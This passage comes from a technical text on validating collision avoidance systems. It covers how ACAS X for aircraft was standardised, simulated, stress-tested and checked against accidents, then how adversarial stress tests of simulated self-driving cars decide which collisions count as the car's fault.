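| What the system must do | RTCA and EUROCAE committees, by consensus | Minimum operational performance standards: DO-185B for TCAS, DO-385A for ACAS Xa |
| Whether a manufacturer's unit is acceptable | The FAA, or EASA in the European Union | Technical standard orders, such as TSO-C219 for ACAS Xa |
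| Whether an aircraft type may carry it | The FAA or EASA | A type certificate or a supplement to one |
| How pilots and controllers use it | The FAA, EASA and other national authorities | Training and procedures guidance |
| What countries should require | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency | Annex 10, which member states follow unless they publish an exemption |

The ACAS Xa standard sets out the logic in 362 algorithms over 489 pages, all written in the programming language Julia, according to Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*. RTCA distributes the tables separately, as 80 MB of data for ACAS Xa and 5 GB for ACAS Xu. The standard leaves out the Markov decision process and the costs from which the designers computed those tables, so an outside evaluator can test what the tables advise but cannot recompute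 them.

Each manufacturer writes its own software from this specification. DO-178C, another RTCA standard, sets out how to show that airborne software meets its requirements. It has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. At the higher levels, developers must trace each requirement to code and to a test, and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. This is evidence that a unit follows the ACAS X standard, but a unit that correctly reproduced a bad advisory from the tables would also pass. Evidence about whether the advice is good comes mostly from simulation.

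### Encounter models and the risk ratio

The US encounter models behind ACAS X are based on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Each model usually consists of two Bayesian networks, which are statistical models of how variables depend on one another. One network covers the starting situation and the other covers what follows. For example, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, so the model draws the speed from a range that depends on the altitude. If it drew the two independently, it would pair light-aircraft speeds with airliner altitudes.

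When air traffic control is in contact with both aircraft, its instructions link their movements, so a "correlated" model generates the two paths together. For aircraft flying visually without this contact, an "uncorrelated" model generates each path separately.

These models describe past traffic. The European validation of ACAS Xa used encounters typical of 2015 and 2016, plus one day in 2018. Its report recommended monitoring the system in service because future traffic might carry risks that were missing from the model. There were too few radar observations of large drones, and Stroeve notes that the developers of ACAS Xu used models of crewed aircraft instead.

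The main safety measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of an NMAC with the system ÷ probability of an NMAC without it

For example, Wu (2021) presented a set of 3,475,077 encounters to an RTCA working group on ACAS Xr. Of these, 3,563 were NMACs as generated, a probability of about 0.10%. Suppose a collision avoidance system leaves 370 of these NMACs unresolved and causes 30 new ones in encounters that would have ended safely. The total is then 400, a probability of about 0.012%, and the risk ratio is 400 ÷ 3,563, or 0.11. The ratio gives induced and unresolved NMACs equal weight, so evaluators often report the two separately.

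Earlier studies found that TCAS reduced risk eightfold when one aircraft had it, a risk ratio of about 0.125, and 62-fold when two did, a ratio of about 0.016.

One comparison of TCAS with ACAS Xa used 75,173,906 simulated encounters. The probability of an NMAC was 4.361 × 10⁻⁴ with TCAS and 3.627 × 10⁻⁴ with ACAS Xa, which is 17% lower. In another set of encounters, ACAS Xa issued about half as many alerts as TCAS. If the simulator drew encounters at their modelled frequencies, the NMAC probabilities correspond to about 32,800 NMACs with TCAS and 27,300 with ACAS Xa. Random variation in that difference would be a few hundred, so chance cannot explain it. Any serious error would have to come from the encounter model or from the simulated pilots and sensors.

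### Choosing between safety and alerts

Besides the risk ratio, the committees consider how often a design alerts when there is no danger, reverses an advisory, or tells aircraft to cross in altitude. Frequent alerts tire pilots and make them trust the system less. Fewer false alarms could therefore make real pilots more likely to comply, but a simulation in which pilots always comply does not capture this benefit.

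Designers tuned ACAS X for 15 months. They simulated a version, compared its results on all the measures, changed the penalties or the added rules, and simulated it again. Each round took a lot of computation, so designers can also use a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation that predicts the results of settings they have not yet simulated.

Holland (2013) reports that the tuned version had 59% less collision risk and a 59% lower alert rate than TCAS. It also issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts and less than half as many reversals and altitude crossings. The reduction in collision risk is much larger than the 17% in the comparison above. The software versions differed, and the encounters may have too, so each risk reduction applies only to the conditions in which it was measured.

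ACAS X could improve on TCAS in both safety and alerts, but further tuning eventually forces a choice. Suppose three versions have these results on the same encounters:

- Version A has 100 NMACs and 1,000 alerts.
- Version B has 110 NMACs and 500 alerts.
- Version C has 120 NMACs and 600 alerts.

Version C is worse than B on both counts, so the designers can drop it. The choice between A and B depends on whether avoiding ten NMACs is worth 500 extra alerts, which more simulation will not settle. The FAA, the European air traffic research programme, manufacturers and pilots' associations all have an interest in the answer. Katz and colleagues describe "preference elicitation" methods that infer the balance these groups want, which the designers can then build into the costs.

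### Stress tests as advice to designers

Testers looked for worst cases long before AST. Drumm (1996) describes a Lincoln Laboratory evaluation of TCAS that aimed to find the limits of the system's performance and predict problems. The simulated aircraft accelerated slightly harder than typical and manoeuvred at the worst possible moment for the system. Three versions of the logic were in use at the time, so the team tested them in pairs.

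AST served the same purpose for ACAS X. Lee and colleagues gave their results to the development team, which used them to guide the design and assess risk. The risk ratio did not include the rates at which AST found failures, because those rates do not reflect how often encounters occur.

### Proofs about the advisory table

In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues used differential dynamic logic to prove when a vertical advisory is safe. For each advisory they worked out a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which an aircraft that follows the advisory cannot have an NMAC. They then compared these regions with the advisories in a prototype of ACAS X.

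A simple case shows what such a region looks like. Two aircraft are in level flight, and the lower one receives an advisory to climb past the other at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If its pilot responds like those in the stress tests, with a five-second delay and a quarter of *g*, its height gain *t* seconds after the advisory, once it is climbing steadily, is:

gain = 25 × (t − 5) − 39 feet

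The 39 feet are the height lost by not reaching the full climb rate at once. To be safe, the aircraft must be at least 100 feet above the other when they come within 500 feet horizontally. If it starts *d* feet below, the advisory is safe when:

d ≤ 25t − 264

With 20 seconds until the aircraft come that close, the climb is safe from up to 236 feet below. With 12 seconds, the limit is 36 feet. If the aircraft starts 100 feet below with 12 seconds left, this climb leads to an NMAC, and descending would be better.

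The full proof covers many combinations of vertical speed and advisory at once. With it, the team found states in which the prototype's advisory lay outside the safe region. A later advisory may still prevent the NMAC, so the team defined a second, wider set of regions for advisories that are safe for the moment and that the system can still correct in time.

The proofs assume that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed and vertical rate, that the system has exact positions and speeds for both aircraft, and that the pilot responds within stated limits. Most of the NMACs that AST found involve an aircraft that turns or changes its vertical rate, so the proofs do not cover them. However, the proofs cover every state that meets their assumptions, while AST examined a few thousand starting situations. A counterexample from the proofs points to a weakness in the table that does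 not depend on the other aircraft turning or changing its vertical rate.

### Flight tests and monitoring

During development, two major flight tests of ACAS Xa covered 279 scripted encounters. Safety rules kept the aircraft apart at all times, so the tests could not measure the risk of an NMAC. They checked the simulators against real equipment, exposed several performance problems, and drew comments from pilots about the alerts.

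Pilots later flew with ACAS Xa in airline-style operation for nine months, across the United States and in ordinary traffic. This trial led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking software. A similar trial of TCAS had led its developers to raise the altitude below which it stays silent.

Testing continues after approval. Every time TCAS or ACAS X issues an advisory, it broadcasts the details, and researchers and regulators collect these messages with radar data on nearby aircraft. The records show where the system alerts too often, and the ACAS X developers used them to reduce unwanted alerts. The records are less informative about collisions because collisions are so rare.

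### The objection about pilots and sensors

Stroeve mainly criticizes validation studies for varying the encounters a great deal but the pilots and sensors very little. Standard studies run each encounter once with perfect sensors. To allow for errors in measured altitude, they then add a random error to the final vertical distance between the aircraft. This works only if the error would not have changed the advisories.

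In one of Stroeve's ACAS Xa examples, both aircraft are descending and only one pilot responds. With perfect sensors, the system first advises that pilot to maintain the descent, then to climb, and the aircraft pass 1,376 feet apart vertically. With small sensor errors, the system sometimes advises the pilot to descend faster instead, and an NMAC follows. Simply adding a typical altitude error of about 76 feet to the 1,376-foot separation would not produce an NMAC.

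To measure the effect, Stroeve generated four sets of 50,000 encounters in which two equipped aircraft would have an NMAC if neither system acted. Simulating the altitude errors during the encounter, instead of adding them afterwards, raised the estimated NMAC probability by these amounts:

| Encounters | Increase for TCAS | Increase for ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns only | 5.6% | 63% |
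| Vertical rate changes only | 8.0% | 20% |
| Turns and vertical rate changes | 5.8% | 10% |

Stroeve suggests that the increases may be larger for ACAS Xa because its designers tuned it too closely to the standard method, but does not test this explanation. The larger increases do not show that ACAS Xa is less safe than TCAS, because each percentage is relative to that system's own earlier estimate, and ACAS Xa started from a considerably lower risk in the encounters with turns or vertical changes.

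These biases matter for a margin of 17%. If the comparison on 75 million encounters had the biases in the third row, the advantage of ACAS Xa would shrink to about 8%. With the biases for horizontal turns, TCAS would perform better than ACAS Xa. Neither adjustment is a proper correction, because Stroeve's sets do not reflect how often each kind of encounter occurs. But the simulation method can affect the result as much as the difference between the systems does.

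Pilots had the largest effect, much larger than the difference between TCAS and ACAS Xa. In the standard ICAO model, a pilot responds to the first advisory after 5 seconds and to later ones after 2.5 seconds, with a fixed acceleration of 0.25 *g*, or 0.35 *g* for reversals and strengthened advisories. Real pilots vary, and the effect is hard to predict. In another ACAS Xa example, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart vertically when both pilots followed the standard model and 450 feet apart when one of them ignored the system. When that pilot instead responded slowly, the aircraft had an NMAC. The slow pilot began to obey the first advisory just as ACAS Xa replaced it, while the other aircraft was already climbing in response to its own reversal.

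Following guidance too strictly can also cause problems for drones. ACAS Xu gives remote pilots guidance for staying well clear of other aircraft before any collision advisory is needed. In *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024) simulated two drones converging at 45 degrees with the same speed. A simulated pilot who followed the guidance strictly never got past the other drone and kept flying beside it, 1.4 km away. Similar standoffs occurred with vertical manoeuvres. Random delays and sensor errors sometimes ended the standoff and let the drone pass behind the other.

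Validators consider whether pilots comply with advisories. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) tested TCAS version 7.1 on 500,000 encounters, it repeated them with several combinations of equipment and pilot response. The usual method for non-compliance combines runs in which both pilots follow advisories with runs in which one pilot does not respond. This leaves out cases in which a pilot responds slowly, neither pilot responds, or a pilot does the opposite of what the system advises.

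### What pilots did with ACAS Xr

Trials with people can supply better figures. Rorie et al. (2023) had six helicopter pilots each fly 60 encounters in a NASA motion simulator with an early version of ACAS Xr. The pilots had instructions to follow advisories unless they thought them unsafe. The version for crewed helicopters blocks advisories to descend below 750 feet above the ground, while the version for remote pilots allows them at lower heights.

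| Phase of flight | Advisories not fully obeyed, crewed version | Advisories not fully obeyed, remote-pilot version |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 18% | 11% |
| Hover | 13% | 46% |
| Approach | No advisories issued | 18% |

All the refusals behind the 46% figure happened because the system told pilots to descend near the ground, and they levelled off or climbed instead. Most of the other refusals happened when the system told pilots to level off and they preferred to climb or descend. In these cases a pilot often moved in a direction the system had not chosen, which may be worse than doing nothing. Six pilots are too few for a precise rate, but the reasons they gave are useful to designers.

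The simulator trial also produced four NMACs, all on approach. Two occurred with the remote-pilot version, whose advisories to level off often failed to create enough separation. The other two occurred with the crewed version, which gave only traffic alerts because the pilots had switched off its advisories, as TCAS crews may do. Pilots took 23 seconds on average to manoeuvre after a traffic alert, compared with six seconds or less after an advisory.

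*Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith) reports a later flight test over Long Island Sound in which no pilot overrode an advisory. But there were only 22 advisories, so the 95% upper bound on the refusal rate is about 13%, close to most of the simulator rates. Software also flew more than half of the responses. The helicopters stayed above 1,500 feet, so the test could not repeat the situation in which pilots had most often refused.

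NASA (2023) presented this research to an RTCA committee as evidence for future standards. Its natural use is to replace the assumption that pilots always follow advisories with compliance rates that depend on altitude and advisory type.

### Überlingen and the reversal logic

The collision over Überlingen on 1 July 2002 killed 71 people. A Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet when the air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended until they collided. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, published its report in 2004.

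The BFU found that the immediate causes were the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending against the advisory. It also criticised international rules, manuals and training for giving incomplete and partly contradictory instructions about what to do when a TCAS advisory conflicts with a controller's instruction. Today pilots must give priority to the advisory, and a controller must stop issuing separation instructions once a crew reports that it is responding to an advisory.

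TCAS version 7.0 also had a weakness. It could reverse its advisories during an encounter, but the reversal could fail to trigger if both aircraft were climbing or descending together and stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. In that case, one aircraft kept receiving an advisory to descend while the other descended with it. European experts had already proposed a change before the accident. A later analysis by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, concluded that the revised logic would have given the Boeing an advisory to climb, which would have prevented the collision if the Boeing's crew had obeyed and the Tupolev had kept descending.

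The change became part of version 7.1, which RTCA published in 2008 as DO-185B. The new logic checks whether the aircraft are still converging vertically despite the advisory and, if they are, reverses the advisory. The European Union required existing aircraft to have the new version by December 2015, more than 13 years after the accident. The delay came partly from the number of aircraft involved and partly from the rule-based design. The Lincoln Laboratory report on version 7.1 even includes an appendix to confirm that a minor change to the display logic would not affect performance.

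The risk ratio was low despite this fault. The fault appears only when one pilot manoeuvres against an advisory. Standard simulations assume full compliance and so exclude this case, and simulations of a pilot who does nothing cover it only partly. A search over the pilots' responses as well as their earlier commands would have a good chance of finding the fault.

### Washington and the altitude limit

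On 29 January 2025, an American Eagle regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary report, the jet's TCAS gave a traffic alert about 19 seconds before impact. It did not advise a maneuver, because TCAS blocks such advisories below roughly 1,000 feet above the ground. Katz and colleagues conclude that the system performed as intended.

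The limit exists because descending close to the ground is dangerous and because aircraft near an airport often pass close to one another safely. Removing it would produce more unwanted advisories during landing, when the crew is busiest. But the limit also means that TCAS protects least where helicopters and airliners mix at low altitude. A risk ratio measured in encounters at higher altitudes does not apply there.

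Replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa would probably not have changed the outcome, since ACAS Xa has similar limits. ACAS Xr, the rotorcraft version, might have helped the helicopter. *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level*, a trade article from Autonomy Global, reports that ACAS Xr gave timely advisories in simulations of the Washington encounter where TCAS did not. The benefit is uncertain, though, because pilots flying near the ground in NASA trials refused many of the advisories from an early version, and the crewed version does not advise a descent at that height.

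In January 2026, the NTSB announced its findings and attributed the collision mainly to how the airspace was designed and managed. The FAA had put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and failed to act on data about the danger, and controllers relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. These failures were in the layers of protection that should act before collision avoidance. The FAA had already closed that stretch of the helicopter route in March 2025 and restricted other helicopter flights near the airport.

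The US Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, but in February 2026 the bill fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House. It would require aircraft that broadcast their position to carry receivers for other aircraft's broadcasts, and would limit the military's exemptions from broadcasting. The receivers would give crews earlier warning at altitudes where TCAS issues no advisory, but pilots would still have to decide what to do.

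### Rules for learned components

ACAS X gained acceptance with computer-optimised tables, which were new for aviation, but the tables are fixed and engineers can inspect any entry. A neural network is also fixed after training, but its individual weights have no meaning that an engineer could check against a requirement. Under DO-178C, developers trace requirements to code, whereas a network's behaviour comes from its training data.

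EASA has gone furthest in filling this gap. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning sets out "learning assurance", a process for showing that the training data suit the task and that the trained model works on data not used in training. The paper covers systems that assist or work with a person, so a network that advises a pilot could fall within it, but one that flies a drone without supervision would not. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

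The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in operation. The FAA plans to begin with low-risk uses and build on existing methods. A joint group of EUROCAE and SAE International has drafted a development standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for models trained before use. It is meant to do for these models what DO-178C does for ordinary software.

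Stroeve argues that the machine-learning principle in EASA's guidance of keeping test data separate from training data should also apply to ACAS X. Engineers separate the two because a model can score well on examples it has already seen and fail on new ones. The ACAS X designers tuned the system's costs using simulations with particular encounter models, pilots and sensor errors. If the approving authority evaluates the system with the same models, it may miss weaknesses that the tuning introduced. It would need its own simulations, with different assumptions about how pilots respond and how sensors fail.

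## A simulated car at a pedestrian crossing

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) first applied AST to a car in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. They deliberately kept the test simple, with one car, one or two pedestrians at a crossing, and a two-lane neighbourhood road with no other traffic. The search soon found collisions, but in two of the three scenarios the pedestrian was to blame. Later researchers have tried several ways to make a search find collisions that the car should have avoided.

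### The car and the pedestrians

The controller was a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from a 2000 study of traffic congestion. It keeps a car in its lane, at a chosen speed and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The team set the speed to 25 miles an hour (11.2 metres per second) and made the car treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. Someone crossing has almost no speed along the road, so the car stops as it would behind a stationary vehicle. It does not respond to anyone who has not yet stepped into the road.

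The formula is much simpler than a deployed driving system. It uses the distance to the nearest pedestrian and the closing speed, and outputs only an acceleration. It can't steer around anyone, predict where a person will go, or interpret camera images. The team state that it is not a safe model. They wanted to show that the search could provoke bad driving.

The state consists of each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car. At every time step, the search sets six numbers for each pedestrian, two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of position and velocity. It can therefore cause a collision through the pedestrians' movements, the measurement errors, or both. A simple filter smooths the measurements before they reach the controller.

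The three scenarios differ in where the pedestrians start, measured from the middle of the car's lane:

- **Scenario 1.** One pedestrian starts 2 metres away and walks towards the lane at 1.4 metres per second.
- **Scenario 2.** One pedestrian starts 4 metres away at the same speed.
- **Scenario 3.** One pedestrian starts 2 metres away, and another starts 5 metres away on the opposite side.

In 2020 Koren and colleagues gave the car's starting distance as 35 metres, which the car covers in about 3.1 seconds. A pedestrian who starts 4 metres away and keeps walking reaches the middle of the lane after 2.9 seconds, almost exactly when the car would. A pedestrian who starts 2 metres away gets there after 1.4 seconds, when the car is still 19 metres away, so the search has to delay that pedestrian to produce a collision.

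### Scoring how unusual a step is

The team assumed that each of the six numbers follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so on average pedestrians keep the same speed and direction and the sensors are accurate. The variances were 0.01 for sideways acceleration and 0.1 for forward acceleration and for each sensor error.

To score a step, the team used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of numbers lies from its average, in standard deviations. For independent numbers x with variances v it is:

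M = √(x₁²/v₁ + … + x₆²/v₆)

A sideways acceleration of 0.2 metres per second squared gives M = 2, and the same acceleration forwards gives M = 0.63. The reward for a step is −log(1 + M), so the rewards are −1.10 and −0.49. A run without a collision receives a total penalty of at least 10,000, far more than any of the reported collisions received.

This score ranks sequences differently from the normal distribution. In the earlier aircraft example, a drift of 1.5 standard deviations in each of four steps was about 33 times as likely as a single swerve of 4. Here the drift's penalty is 4 × log 2.5 = 3.7 and the swerve's is log 5 = 1.6, so the swerve scores better. The collision with the best score may therefore not be the most likely one under the team's own model of pedestrians.

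### Tree search against a neural network

The team compared the seed-based tree search from the ACAS X tests with deep reinforcement learning. In the latter, a neural network chooses the disturbances, as it did in the later tests of ACAS sXu. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Scenario | Simulator calls, tree search | Simulator calls, network | Score, tree search | Tree search score without sensor noise | Score, network |
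|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| 2 | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

The network found a better-scoring collision than the tree search every time. In scenario 1, most of the difference comes from sensor noise. The tree search's seeds produce small random sensor errors at every step, and the penalties for them add up even when the errors don't contribute to the collision. In scenario 3, a wide gap remains without the noise, because a single seed sets the movements of both pedestrians and the tree search cannot make one pedestrian move less erratically without changing how the other moves.

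The team reports that the network needed less than 1% of the simulator calls that the tree search needed, but this is true only of scenarios 1 and 3. In scenario 2 the figure is 43%. The counts are also hard to compare, because the team multiplied the average number of calls the tree search needed to find a collision by 100, to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search averaged about 18,500 calls in scenario 2, far fewer than the network's 800,000. In the other two scenarios, where collisions were harder to produce, it averaged 4.9 million and 16 million calls, still far more than the network needed.

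*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) points out that the network needs access to the simulator's internal state and must be retrained for every starting condition. The paper reports that a revised solver can handle previously intractable problems.

### Collisions that the car did not cause

The collision in scenario 2 exposed a fault in the controller. The car ignores people until they are in the road, which leaves it little time to brake. The remedy is to make it take account of people beyond the kerb. The team blamed the pedestrian for the collisions in scenarios 1 and 3. In the collision that the tree search found for scenario 1, the pedestrian almost stops and then turns sharply into the car, so it doesn't reveal a fault that a developer could fix.

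Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) encountered an extreme form of the problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They simulated two cars, one behind the other, with a pedestrian on each side of the crossing, and counted any approach within half a metre as a failure. Ordinary AST found 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian came too close to the leading car, typically after it had stopped well short of the crossing.

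They first tried giving the search a bonus for failures that differed from those it had already found. With the bonus, the search returned four failures in which the leading car braked too little for a pedestrian and six in which the second car came too close to the first. The pedestrian still caused the other 15.

AST already penalises unlikely behaviour, and more accurate probabilities would remove some of these cases. The pedestrians in this model do not react to cars, so one who walks steadily into the side of a stationary car gets a perfect score, because holding course is the average behaviour. Almost any real person would stop. But the likelihood of a collision does not show who was at fault, since people do step out without looking and a car may handle a rare situation badly. The penalty also only ranks the collisions possible from a given start, so if the pedestrian causes all of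 them, that includes the best-scoring one.

### Responsibility-sensitive safety

A second answer is to count a collision only if the car broke a formal rule of responsible driving. The best-known set of rules comes from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, where Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). They begin with the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident. If traffic surrounds it on all sides, it cannot stop a neighbour from driving into it. RSS aims instead for a car that never causes an accident, and has five main rules:

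1. Do not hit anyone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance. If the car behind is travelling at v₁ and the one in front at v₂, the safe gap is:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

Here ρ is the response time of the car behind, *a* is the most it may accelerate during that time, *b* is how hard it must then brake, and *B* is the hardest the car in front can brake. For the car at the crossing, with a person standing in its lane and required braking of 0.7 *g*, the safe gap is 9.1 metres if the response time is zero. The gap grows to 15.7 metres if the response time is half a second and the car may accelerate at up to 0.1 *g* during it.

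A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short, and the car must then respond in whichever direction became unsafe last. If a pedestrian is already in the lane when the car gets too close, the car must brake. If the car is already too close when the pedestrian steps in from the side, these two formulas require only that the car not move sideways towards the pedestrian.

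Corso and colleagues labelled every time step as proper or improper under these formulas. In their modified search, a collision counts as a failure only if the share of improper steps exceeds a threshold. They also replaced the miss distance in the penalty with this share, on the assumption that a car behaving improperly is closer to a collision. (The published formula has the opposite sign and would reward proper driving, which looks like a misprint.)

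They trained the search once with each reward on the one-pedestrian crossing, drew 1,000 disturbance sequences from each trained search, and kept those that ended in a collision. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the RSS reward, every collision included some improper driving, which took up more than a quarter of the time steps in most of them. Part of this result follows automatically from the new definition of failure, but it also shows that such collisions existed and that the search could reach them. In one collision, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

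### Whether a competent driver could have avoided it

Another approach compares the automated system with a reference driver. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, describes how a careful and competent driver would respond, and researchers have turned this standard into computer models. A collision counts against the system if the model would have avoided it in the same encounter. The model serves as the baseline, as TCAS did in the comparison with ACAS X.

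In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) built this standard into the search. Their adversary controls whichever nearby vehicle poses the most relevant threat and can switch to another as the traffic changes. They tested a learned path planner in scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of urban driving. The main reference driver would have avoided 88.7% of the collisions found, about twice the share for the best of three earlier methods.

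The figure falls to 79.7% with a Japanese model of a competent driver and rises to 97.1% with RSS. All three references would have avoided 73.8% of the collisions, while 2.2% were unavoidable for all three. Whether the remaining 24% count as avoidable depends on which reference the tester chooses. At roundabouts, the main reference driver would have avoided only 57.5% of the collisions. Xiao and colleagues link this to the driver's reliance on braking, which resolves fewer conflicts when vehicles approach along curves.

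*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a cruder test that needs no driver model. It counts a collision as avoidable if, at some sampled moment in the two seconds before impact, the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. At 11.2 metres per second, the stopping distance in this test is 11.1 metres, including a 1.5-metre margin but no reaction time. Taken literally, the test counts a collision as avoidable even if the road was clear until someone jumped out a second before impact. *Teach-to-Crash* calls the result only weak evidence of a correctable fault.

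### Rules for the adversary: Dynasto

Testers can also restrict the other road user, so that collisions it causes unfairly don't count as failures. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) does this for two cars on a simulated two-lane highway. The adversary can speed up, slow down, change lanes or keep its speed and lane. A collision is invalid if the adversary cuts in too close, brakes when it is less than the safe distance ahead of the car being tested, or accelerates into the back of that car. These rules draw on ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based testing of automated driving.

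Dynasto searches in two stages, with a total budget of 4,000 runs:

1. For 3,000 runs, reinforcement learning trains the adversary. It earns a small reward for getting dangerously close and a bonus of 30 for a valid collision, and pays a penalty for an invalid one.
2. For the remaining 1,000 runs, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far, varies the starting positions, speeds, headings and lanes. The adversary repeats a recorded attack while the ego vehicle reacts afresh, and the same rules decide whether a collision is valid.

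The systems tested were two small neural networks that earlier researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to drive fast, avoid collisions and keep right. One network had trained with one other car, and the second with four cautious cars. All of these cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, so neither network had trained in traffic designed to be difficult.

Dynasto found about 200 distinct valid failures in each controller. Humeniuk and colleagues compared it with several baselines on the same budget. The strongest baseline used the validity rules in training but omitted the second stage. Dynasto found 60% to 70% more valid failures than this baseline, which implies that the baseline found roughly 120. The next best was a genetic algorithm that fixed the adversary's actions in advance. It beat both random actions and an earlier reinforcement learning method that rewarded every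 collision equally. The earlier method probably did worse because it spent effort on invalid collisions.

The 200 failures fall into about 12 patterns per controller. In several, the ego vehicle changes lanes into a car beside it or merges too close in front of one, and in another it does not brake when the car ahead slows down. These are plain driving errors, so the rules correctly count them as valid failures. But the rules are lenient about distance. They use a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, and at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) they allow the adversary to brake from 10 metres ahead if both cars are travelling at the same speed. With a reaction time of one second, the minimum would be 30 metres, and some of the valid failures might become invalid.

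### Adjusting how hard the adversary presses

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, control the adversary's behavior with an adjustable angle α between 0 and 90 degrees instead of a fixed boundary. The adversary's reward is sin α times a score for obstructing the ego vehicle plus cos α times a score for making progress itself, with further terms for collisions and leaving the road. At 9 degrees it mostly tries to make progress, and at 81 degrees it mostly obstructs the ego vehicle.

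The team tested a rule-based controller, a neural network, and a neural network with memory at a junction without traffic lights. They counted a decision failure when the other car had the right of way and the ego vehicle neither yielded nor reduced the risk. This criterion is based on the third RSS rule.

| Intensity (α) | Rule-based | Network | Network with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9° | 0% | 0% | 40% |
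| 27° | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 45° | 28% | 44% | 32% |
| 63° | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 81° | 98% | 96% | 100% |

The adversary loses a point for a collision at angles up to 27 degrees and gains one at larger angles. This abrupt change probably explains much of the rise in failures at 45 degrees. At 63 degrees the adversary lingers in the ego vehicle's lane and almost every run fails, so the top two levels are of little use for comparing the controllers. The low levels are more informative. There, the network with memory failed in 40% of runs against a car with little incentive to obstruct it, although Guo, Xu and colleagues consider this network the most robust.

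As a baseline, they ran an earlier adversarial method against the plain network at 45 degrees. It caused decision failures in 6% of runs, compared with 70% for their own method. Their method caused collisions in 96% of its runs, so at least a quarter of its runs ended in a collision without a decision failure. The table above gives only 44% for what appears to be the same test, and the paper does not explain the difference, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

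### What a filter for blame leaves out

Each of these filters can discard collisions that a defensive driver would have avoided. Suppose RSS assumes a response time of half a second, so that the safe gap at the crossing is 15.7 metres, and a child runs into the lane 12 metres ahead. The sideways distance becomes unsafe last, so under the formulas that Corso and colleagues used, the car counts as behaving properly as long as it does not swerve towards the child. A car that reacts in a tenth of a second and brakes at 0.7 *g* can stop in 10.3 metres, but the filter would still discard the collision if that car hit the child. Dynasto likewise discards every collision that follows an unsafe cut-in, although human drivers cut in like that and an alert driver can often brake in time.

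Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They want a car to be cautious enough to compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes, and the fifth rule requires it to avoid an accident when it can. They also argue that an overly defensive car would confuse other drivers and block traffic. A car that guarded against every possible mistake would have to drive very slowly past everyone on the pavement, so a standard has to require less caution than that.

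This is a fair defence of RSS as a whole, but a weaker defence of the filters researchers have built from it. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) leaves out the fourth and fifth rules as too vague to formalise, and Corso and colleagues used only the distance rules. The mathematical guarantee does not make up for the missing rules, because the proof assumes that other vehicles act responsibly, as *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains. A competent-driver model comes closer to the fifth rule, since it tests directly whether a competent driver could have avoided the crash. But it excuses an automated car for any collision the reference driver could not have avoided, including those that faster reactions or steering would have prevented.

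A developer can avoid most of the loss by labelling collisions instead of deleting them. Fault is a sensible guide to what to repair first, but an estimate of how often a car hits people has to include every collision, whoever caused it. Developers can also use the labels to find where the car may not be cautious enough. In the results from Xiao and colleagues, they would look at the 24% of collisions that some reference drivers would have avoided and others would not.

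## Estimating how often a driving policy crashes

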